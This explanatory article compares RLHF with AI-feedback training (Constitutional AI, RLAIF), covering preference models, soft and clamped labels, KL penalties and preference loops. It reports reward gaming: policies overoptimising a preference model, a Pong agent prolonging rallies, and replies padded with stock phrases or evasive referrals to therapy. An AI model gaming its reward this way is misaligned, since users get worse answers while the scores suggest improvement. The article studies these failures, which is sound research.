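# Training a preference model on an AI's own judgements, compared with the human-preference reward model

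## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model (many papers call it a reward model), learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a single score. The language model is then trained to write answers that score highly. During this training it is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule that picks the next action. Here, each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

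Developers train language models on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual intuition that comparisons help because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### Why the reward comes from a model

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts and receives a reward, and training adjusts its parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. A person could give the rewards, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a reward function fitted to their choices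 scored the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as they did when ordinary reinforcement learning used the true reward. A hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people gave in less than an hour.

Language models run into the same shortage of human judgements. For its reinforcement-learning phase, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used 137,000 prompts from its main dataset and another 369,000 written by a language model. Every answer to these prompts needed a score, but the main dataset held only about 140,000 human comparisons. So even in RLHF, the immediate reward for each answer comes from a model rather than a person, and human judgement affects the policy only through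 that model.

Researchers moved from robots to text over a few years. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four responses to a text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows general instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT's training has three phases.

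### Phase one: supervised fine-tuning

Training starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next token on a large body of text. Such a model can continue a question as easily as answer it. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers, and the training set for this phase held about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning raised the probability that the model assigned to each next token of those answers. The fine-tuned model already behaves more or less like an assistant. It also produces most of the answers that raters compare and serves as the fixed reference point in phase three.

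Not every developer runs this supervised phase. Bai and colleagues went straight to comparisons, starting from a model they had trained to behave as if a fixed set of example dialogues preceded every conversation.

### Phase two: the preference model

Ouyang and colleagues built the preference model from the fine-tuned language model. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and had the network output one number instead. This number is $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a complete answer.

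People supply choices, though, and the network outputs scores. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

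Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become probable under this formula. For a pair in which the rater preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

with the natural logarithm, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. Suppose the preference model scores the winner at 2.0 and the loser at 1.0. The gap is 1.0, the predicted probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. Had the rater chosen the other answer, the model would have given that choice only a 27 percent chance and the loss would be 1.31. With equal scores the prediction is 50 percent and the loss 0.69 either way. Widening the gap in the right direction to 3.0 brings the loss down to 0.05, so training pushes the scores apart wherever raters are consistent and holds them close together wherever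 raters split.

Adding 100 to both scores gives 102.0 and 101.0. The gap is still 1.0, so the prediction remains 73 percent and the loss 0.31. The data therefore do not determine where zero lies, and a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to other scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, which is convenient for the next phase and does not change any prediction.

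Christiano and colleagues let raters call two clips a tie. The target then gave each clip a probability of one half, so the loss weighted the two possible outcomes equally. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is clearly better.

#### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors had passed a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful output. OpenAI's training set for the preference model had 33,000 prompts, so it contained at least roughly 200,000 pairs.

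Bai and colleagues recruited most of their raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest on Upwork, and checked the quality of their writing rather than whether they agreed with others. Raters held open-ended conversations with the model and at each turn chose the more "helpful and honest" of two answers. The instructions were deliberately brief, so raters relied mostly on their own judgement. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the *more* harmful of the two. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons in total, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons for summarisation alone. Such projects thus usually collect tens to hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

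Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. These figures give a sense of what counts as a good preference model. OpenAI's predicted the choices of the labellers it had trained on with 72 percent accuracy, and those of labellers it had never met with 70 percent. (Raters also have shared biases, which a preference model can pick up along with everything else.)

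Current practice looks much the same as before. According to Lambert, raters usually mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

### Phase three: reinforcement learning against the score

The third phase needs prompts but no human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the preference model scores the finished answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then updates the policy in small steps, making the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely. The process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

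Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the preference model makes mistakes and training finds them. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

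The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and answers $y$ that the policy writes to them. The policy's probability distribution over possible answers to $x$ is $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$, and the frozen starting model's is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model.

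If the policy becomes 20 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, that answer loses 0.3 from its score when $\beta = 0.1$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer an answer with a 0.3 advantage over another 57 percent of the time. A smaller improvement would not offset the penalty for this shift.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the preference model was trained on. It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice, since Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001 and thought it might be wholly unnecessary. They also write that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, beyond simplicity and consistency with earlier work.

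### Overoptimisation and staleness

Overoptimisation means training against a preference model until its score rises while real quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they trained summarisation policies against the same preference model with varying intensity and had people compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, people preferred the summaries less often than the preference model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

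At one stage of the Anthropic project, many dialogue policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a stock evasive reply already gets a very good harmlessness score.

Measuring the effect with people costs a great deal, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people. A fixed "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs. Smaller preference models trained on those labels, policies trained against the smaller models, and the gold model supplied the true score throughout. Under reinforcement learning the true score followed

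$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each preference model. The curve climbs, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. Larger preference models gave better true scores, and so did more comparisons, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the preference models barely beat chance at any size. The KL penalty did little in these experiments except stop the drift sooner: the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may be sensitive to training settings, and a gold model is of course only a stand-in for people.

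Staleness is a preference model's loss of accuracy as the policy's answers drift away from those the model was trained on. The term comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which notes that the preference model typically learns from the initial policy's answers and then has to score answers from a policy that has since changed. Staleness is one cause of overoptimisation, but probably not the only one, because Gao and colleagues also found overoptimisation when they left the policy unchanged and kept only the highest-scoring of many sampled answers.

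Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns. When they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained their preference models and policies about once a week on new comparisons of the latest policies' answers. To separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only early data and the other an even mixture of early and later data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Even with the new comparisons, the final preference model picked the answer people had chosen in only 67 percent of the latest pairs, where both answers tended to be good, compared with 74 percent of the early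 pairs.

Retraining the preference model also seems to bring gains that the KL penalty cannot. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tuning $\beta$ raised the true score, as measured by a gold model, but periodically retraining the preference model and correcting it for drift raised the score further. Overoptimisation is still a problem. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry preference models as the standard reward in RLHF and lists overoptimisation among the failures of those trained once on fixed data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that a policy therefore has to improve on independent tests, because a higher score from the preference model it trained against is weak evidence of improvement.

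Every round of retraining needs new labels, and human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says a smaller one costs about $500,000. This is why reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model makes some or all of the comparisons, is appealing. In the notation of the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF replaces $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ with $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that an AI judge prefers the first answer.

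## How a model's judgements become a preference model

Anthropic published the first version of RLAIF in December 2022, eight months after its RLHF paper on helpful and harmless assistants. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and had a language model use it to compare answers. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

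Training begins with a supervised stage. A model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, criticises its answer according to a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. It repeats the criticism and rewriting until there are four revisions per prompt. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The fine-tuned model already behaves less harmfully, so the reinforcement learning that starts from it is shorter. This supervised stage produces no comparisons for training the preference model.

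### From two answers to a soft label

The reinforcement-learning stage starts with the fine-tuned model writing two answers to each red-team prompt (a prompt meant to draw out harmful behaviour). The same model is the starting policy, so the answers in the comparisons resemble those the preference model will later score, at least early in training. Bai and colleagues suspected that this match improves the results.

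In RLHF, a person would now pick one of the two answers. Here a second language model, the feedback model, makes this choice by answering a multiple-choice question. Its input starts with a few worked examples of the task, followed by the conversation, one principle, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The examples are needed because the feedback model was usually a pretrained model, which can only continue a text, and they make a letter the natural continuation.

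Apart from those examples, the principle is the only statement of what counts as better. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One requires the feedback model to pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another names Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as models, and a third favours the more family-friendly answer. Three of the 16 discourage answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. Three mention helpfulness, so the labels measure something a little broader than harmlessness. Bai and colleagues chose the wording in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They found that drawing from all 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using a single one, but did not quantify the difference.

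The feedback model does not need to write anything. The label comes from the probabilities it gives to the two options as the next token. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are their log-probabilities, the label gives answer B the probability

$$p_B = \frac{e^{\ell_B}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}} = \sigma(\ell_B - \ell_A)$$

and answer A the rest. The function $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley-Terry model.

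Suppose the log-probabilities are $-1.2$ for (A) and $-0.4$ for (B). The probabilities are then 0.30 and 0.67, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.03. Rescaling the two so that they add up to one gives the soft label, 0.31 for (A) and 0.69 for (B). A hard label would record only that (B) won.

In Anthropic's earlier RLHF project, crowdworkers also rated how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues used those ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

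Lee and colleagues obtained their labels in nearly the same way, using the tokens "1" and "2" instead of letters. They had the model make each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because the order can affect a language model's choice. A later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describes the same technique of extracting the label tokens' probabilities, renormalising them and training the preference model on the result.

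### From soft labels to scores

The preference model has the same form as in RLHF. Let $\Delta = r(x, y_B) - r(x, y_A)$ be the gap between the two scores. The predicted probability that B is better is $\sigma(\Delta)$, and the loss compares this prediction with the label:

$$\text{loss} = -p_B \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p_B) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

When $p_B = 1$, the second term vanishes, leaving the RLHF loss. A human choice is therefore a special case in which one answer has all the probability.

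The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p_B$. It is zero when the prediction equals the label, which for the 31/69 label happens at

$$\Delta = \log \frac{0.69}{0.31} = 0.8$$

This is also the difference between the two log-probabilities, $-0.4 - (-1.2)$. The best score gap therefore equals the feedback model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. The loss is 0.62 at a gap of 0.8, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 0.98 when they are 3.0 apart, so training moves the gap toward 0.8 from either direction.

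Lee and colleagues call this "a form of model distillation", which means training one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. The preference model learns from only a small part of the feedback model's output, one probability for each pair of answers. Its input contains the conversation and an answer but no principle, so it has to score every answer by a single standard learned from labels made under 16 different principles.

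### Why hard labels behave differently

With a hard label for B, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$. This is negative at every gap, so the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, from 0.37 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.05 at a gap of 3.0, and no finite gap minimises it. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends, often after a single pass through the data, and because other comparisons pull the scores in other directions.

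Human labels contain many such contrary comparisons. Suppose raters judge 100 nearly identical pairs and choose B in 69 of them. The preference model cannot distinguish the pairs, so it gives them all about the same gap. Its average loss over the 100 hard labels then equals the soft-label loss for 69 percent, and the gap that minimises it is again 0.8. Disagreement between raters therefore has the same effect as a soft label. In the earlier RLHF project, Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps matched the raters' choices. The match was very close for a preference model trained on helpfulness comparisons, while one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident.

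A feedback model disagrees with itself much less. If each label records only the option the model finds more probable, all 100 pairs are labelled B, and the data don't distinguish a 69 percent preference from a 99 percent one. Drawing principles at random restores some variation, but only for pairs on which the principles lead to different choices.

This may be why Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when the feedback model answered without written reasoning. They guessed that soft labels did better because they were well calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the answers given a 70 percent probability are the better ones. The feedback model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on a set of test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

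Soft labels do not always work better than hard ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared the two for models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. There was no significant difference on unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better after filtering. The soft labels came from sampling eight continuations of each step, which gives a crude estimate and often gives a correct step a label below 1. A language model's probabilities for (A) and (B) are a different quantity, so the result does not contradict Bai and colleagues. But it suggests that soft labels are useful only if their probabilities are reliable.

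### Written reasoning and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues also used chain-of-thought prompting, asking the feedback model to write out an argument step by step before it chose. They then read the probabilities of (A) and (B) as before. For this version they replaced the pretrained model with the helpful-only RLHF model, which typically writes better arguments.

But the argument usually names the winning option before the model reaches the final letter, so the probabilities lie close to 0 and 1. They show which answer the argument favoured and almost nothing about how close the comparison was. A probability of 98 percent has a best score gap of $\log(0.98/0.02) = 3.9$, almost five times the gap in the earlier example. Policies trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses.

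Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping, which means forcing every probability into a fixed range. They first tried 20 to 80 percent, which lowered the best gap for the 98 percent verdict to 1.4 and improved the results slightly. Narrowing the range to 40 to 60 percent lowered the gap to 0.4 and improved the results further, so they used that range for their main experiments.

Clamping to 40–60 percent discards a lot of information, since verdicts of 61, 90 and 98 percent all become 60 percent. Nearly all the reasoned verdicts were already close to 0 or 100 percent, so most labels must have ended up at exactly 40 or 60 percent. Such a label is in effect a hard label with a limit on the score gap, and it treats every confident verdict as having a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

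Bai and colleagues do not explain why such weak labels worked best, beyond the remark about extreme responses. One possible reason is that smaller score gaps give the KL penalty more force, though this depends on the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.4 offsets the penalty for making an answer up to about 55 times as likely as under the starting model, because $0.1 \times \log 55 = 0.4$. For an advantage of 3.9 the factor is roughly $10^{17}$, so the penalty provides effectively no restraint. But Anthropic kept the settings of its earlier project, where $\beta$ was only 0.001, and at that value the penalty hardly restrains the policy in either case.

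The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is probably a better explanation. The same preference model also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, which had hard labels with no cap. Smaller gaps for harmlessness give the helpfulness comparisons more influence on the final score, and a policy that still has to be helpful has less room for extreme reactions. No published experiment has tested this explanation on the original data.

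#### Alternatives to clamping

Averaging over several arguments for each comparison would give a label that reflects the strength of the preference. If four out of five arguments lead to 98 percent for B and the fifth leads to 98 percent for A, the average for B is 79 percent and the best gap between the two answers' scores is 1.3. Bai and colleagues averaged over five arguments when they tested how well language models pick the better answer on 438 comparison questions, and accuracy rose slightly. For the training labels, they used one argument per comparison. Using five would have required generating five times as much text for more than 180,000 comparisons.

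Another option is to soften the probabilities with a temperature, a number that divides the log-probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which Bai and colleagues cite for the calibration of their labels, briefly examined RLHF policies. They appeared very miscalibrated, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. At that temperature, a 98 percent verdict becomes 83 percent and a 90 percent verdict becomes 71 percent, which keeps their order, whereas clamping makes them equal. Temperature cannot do much, however, when the model writes out an argument before its verdict. Once the model has written which option is better, the probability left on the other option is a poor measure of how often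 a fresh argument would have favoured it.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how much written reasoning sharpens a judge's probabilities. Four language models judged pairs of answers with a known human preference, both with and without reasoning. On one test set, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgement of which answer was better from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

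Reasoning, which sharpened the models' probabilities, usually lowered accuracy when the models gave numerical scores. It generally raised accuracy when they picked one of two answers, as in Constitutional AI, except for GPT-4o on one of the two test sets. Across all formats, averaging over a model's probabilities was more accurate than taking its single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases, which supports the idea that the probabilities carry useful information. However, Wang and colleagues did not train preference models. They note that earlier work that trained models on such probabilities, including that of Lee and colleagues, never compared the probabilities with labels taken from the judge's written verdict.

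The evidence for training the preference model itself on soft labels without reasoning and clamped labels with reasoning therefore comes largely from what Bai and colleagues observed in 2022. They list these choices among strategies that "*qualitatively*" seemed to produce more diverse and better responses, but report no win rates for the different kinds of label.

The issue has become more relevant since then, because judges now usually reason before giving a verdict. Lambert's RLHF course lecture, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, describes reading off the probabilities of (A) and (B) as the earlier approach. In the modern approach, the feedback model explains its reasoning and then selects an answer. His book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a widely used prompt of this kind, for a short explanation followed by a verdict for either answer or a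 third option. Training a preference model on the verdict alone means using hard labels again.

### The mixed data and the reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues trained the preference model in Constitutional AI on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people, so AI labels made up 57 percent of the data. Anthropic had earlier collected 44,000 human labels for harmlessness, about a quarter of the number the feedback model produced. The team could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but they used no human labels for harmlessness because they wanted to show that the technique works without them. They expected that AI feedback could also replace the human labels for helpfulness, but left this to future work.

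Language models also wrote most of the prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained model wrote the other 140,335 after being shown examples. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues added 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts, all written by a model. In total, people wrote only about 14 percent of the nearly 1.3 million prompts.

Besides the principles, human judgement entered the process through the helpfulness comparisons and the worked examples for the feedback model. It also entered through the helpful-only RLHF model, which was trained using human comparisons. That model wrote the revisions for the supervised stage and, in one version, the reasoned verdicts. Lee and colleagues relied less on human judgement. Their feedback model had never gone through reinforcement learning, and it supplied every label for the preference model.

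After the feedback model has produced the labels, the rest of the pipeline is "exactly the same as RLHF", according to Bai and colleagues. In their evaluation, crowdworkers rated the resulting policies as more harmless than policies trained on human labels.

The weaknesses of RLHF carry over too. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh towards harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers, which Bai and colleagues recognised as overoptimisation. The preference model also still becomes outdated as the policy changes if its labels come only from the starting policy's answers. Bai and colleagues pointed out that a feedback model could keep labelling new answers during training, automating the regular updates that had previously needed crowdworkers, but they did not try this in their paper.

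Some later projects have dropped the separate preference model. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) replicated Constitutional AI with the open model Llama 3-8B, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

### How far the model judges itself

In Bai and colleagues' method, the feedback model was either a pretrained model or the helpful-only RLHF model, while the policy started from a third model, which had been fine-tuned on revisions. All three belonged to the same family of Anthropic models, but each was a different checkpoint, meaning a different set of trained parameters. Bai and colleagues present the method as a form of self-improvement and write that the labels come from "the language model itself", which is true only in a loose sense. A few lines later they describe the feedback model as independent.

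Lee and colleagues separated these cases more carefully. In their main experiments, Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled answers for a PaLM 2 Extra-Small policy. They then used an Extra-Small feedback model for summarisation, but they explain that this is not strict self-improvement, because the feedback model had general instruction training and the policy had training on Reddit summaries. The feedback model and the policy started as the same checkpoint in only one experiment, on helpful dialogue. That experiment used direct scoring, in which the feedback model's score is the reward and there is no preference model.

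| Experiment | Feedback model | Starting policy | Relation | Preference model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, without reasoning | Pretrained model | Model fine-tuned on revisions | Same family | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues, with reasoning | Helpful-only RLHF model | Model fine-tuned on revisions | Same family | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, main experiments | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 XS | Same family, larger feedback model | Yes |
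| Lee and colleagues, same-size summarisation | PaLM 2 XS with instruction training | PaLM 2 XS with summary training | Same size, different checkpoint | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue with direct scoring | PaLM 2 XS with instruction training | The same model | Same checkpoint (self-judging) | No |

So neither paper trained a preference model on the judgements of the same checkpoint that became the policy. When the feedback model is larger, the policy may improve by learning from the larger model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. When one checkpoint is both the feedback model and the starting policy, any improvement has to come from judgements that checkpoint could already make. Even then, the two models are identical only at the start of training, because each update changes the policy but not the feedback model.

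### The two pipelines side by side

The pipelines differ mainly in where the standard for a good answer comes from. In Anthropic's RLHF project, it came from the crowdworkers' own judgement, and about 20 people produced some 80 percent of the data that Bai and colleagues collected on Mechanical Turk. Their standard isn't written down and exists only in the pattern of their choices. In Constitutional AI, the standard is written down and fits on a page. But words such as "ethical" and "wise" leave much open, and the feedback model applies them according to what it learned in its own training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the preferences in such a system come from whatever does the labelling rather than from a sample of people.

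Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about RLAIF that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. Random errors by many raters partly cancel out as the number of comparisons grows, but a mistake that the feedback model makes every time remains however many labels it produces.

A written standard is also easier to change than a set of human labels. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects at all. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead, and they instructed the crowdworkers who evaluated the new models accordingly. But they kept the old comparisons, so the preference model they trained on human labels as a baseline probably still rewarded evasion. When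 policies trained on AI labels turned out too harsh or accusatory, the team rewrote the principles, and the answers seemed to improve.

When a developer rewrites a principle, the old labels no longer apply. The feedback model has to judge the comparisons again, and the developer has to train a new preference model and repeat the reinforcement learning. Using a feedback model instead of people makes only the labelling cheaper, but Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between one dollar and more than ten, and an AI comparison less than one cent. At these rates, relabelling Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would cost under 2,000 dollars with a feedback model and from about 180,000 to more than 1.8 million dollars with people.

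| Stage | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | Language models write two or more answers to each prompt | Same |
| Stating the criterion | The developer gives instructions, and raters fill the gaps with their own judgement | The developer writes principles, and the feedback model's training determines how it applies them |
| Labelling | Paid human raters | A feedback model, usually not the same checkpoint as the policy |
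| What a label records | One person's choice, usually as a hard label | The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers under one principle, as a soft label, or as a clamped or hard label after written reasoning |
| Training the preference model | Bradley-Terry model with a loss on score gaps | Same model and same loss, with a probability in place of a choice |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy maximises the preference model's score, minus a KL penalty | Same |
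| Changing the criterion | New instructions, new human comparisons, then a new preference model and policy | New principles, automatic relabelling, then a new preference model and policy |

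## What theory says a distilled preference model can learn

With enough comparisons and a flexible enough network, the gap between a preference model's scores for two answers approaches the log-odds that the labeller prefers one to the other. If 70 percent of the labels favour answer B, its score ends up $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ above the other answer's. What the 70 percent means depends on whether people or a feedback model supplied the labels.

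### What the score stands for

For a pool of raters, the 70 percent is the share of their choices that went to B. Every rater may find the two answers close and pick B seven times out of ten, or seven raters in ten may always pick B and the other three never do. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the score as a latent utility, a hidden measure of quality that noisy choices partly reveal. This interpretation suits the first case, but in the second the score is closer to a vote count. When each rater judges a pair only once, the data look the same in both cases.

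The score does not measure how much people care in either case. If every rater prefers response B to response A for its tidier formatting, the gap between the two scores grows without limit. If 60 percent prefer B because they noticed dangerous advice in A that the others missed, the gap is only 0.41.

When a feedback model gives response B a 70 percent preference, that number is its confidence that B is better. The model can be 99 percent confident that B is slightly better when people would split 60 to 40 in B's favor. This counts as a success under label agreement whenever the rater picked B, but the fitted reward gap is 4.6 instead of the 0.41 that the human split implies.

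The size of the gap matters because reinforcement learning amplifies it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, restate a standard result: the policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a preference model fits its labels exactly, and a policy is trained against it with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. At the optimum, the policy's starting odds of giving answer B rather than A are multiplied by the labeller's odds of preferring B, raised to the power $1/\beta$. A 70/30 split in favour of B multiplies them by 2.3 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 4,800 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction, and at a small $\beta$ the answer that 30 percent of people wanted almost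 disappears.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for labels. They can extend the developer's judgement to new cases, serve as evidence about what is good, or carry authority because the raters speak for a wider public. Under this scheme, Constitutional AI combines roles. Choosing the principles extends the developer's judgement, while the feedback model's verdicts count as evidence or authority depending on what the model draws on to reach them. The case for treating a confidence score as authority seems weak, though. A 70/30 split in a representative sample shows what people want, but a model's 70 percent confidence does so only if its confidence tracks such splits.

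### When the judgements go in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so the score gaps around any loop of answers must add up to zero. Suppose the labels favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with 70 percent probability. Matching these labels would require a gap of 0.85 for each pair, but the three gaps would then add up to about 2.5. If the dataset contains each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, and the preference model predicts 50 percent for every pair.

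A loop of preferences with unequal strengths can be worse. Suppose the labeller prefers A to B 90 percent of the time, B to C 90 percent of the time, and C to A 60 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fit ranks the answers A, B, C and predicts that A beats C 70 percent of the time, although the labeller preferred C in most direct comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons of A and C as of each other pair, the ranking reverses to C, B, A. The scores therefore depend partly on how often the developer samples each pair.

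Even a careful labeller can produce preference loops. For example, principles of accuracy, kindness and brevity might rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively. Each ranking is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each under two of the three principles. Three human raters with those rankings would produce the same loop, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox.

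In Constitutional AI, such a loop would not appear directly in the data, because each prompt had only two answers. The network still has to apply one scoring rule to many similar prompts, so its scores are a compromise between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. A model that takes both answers as input could represent a loop, but reinforcement learning needs a score for one answer at a time.

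### Averaging over principles

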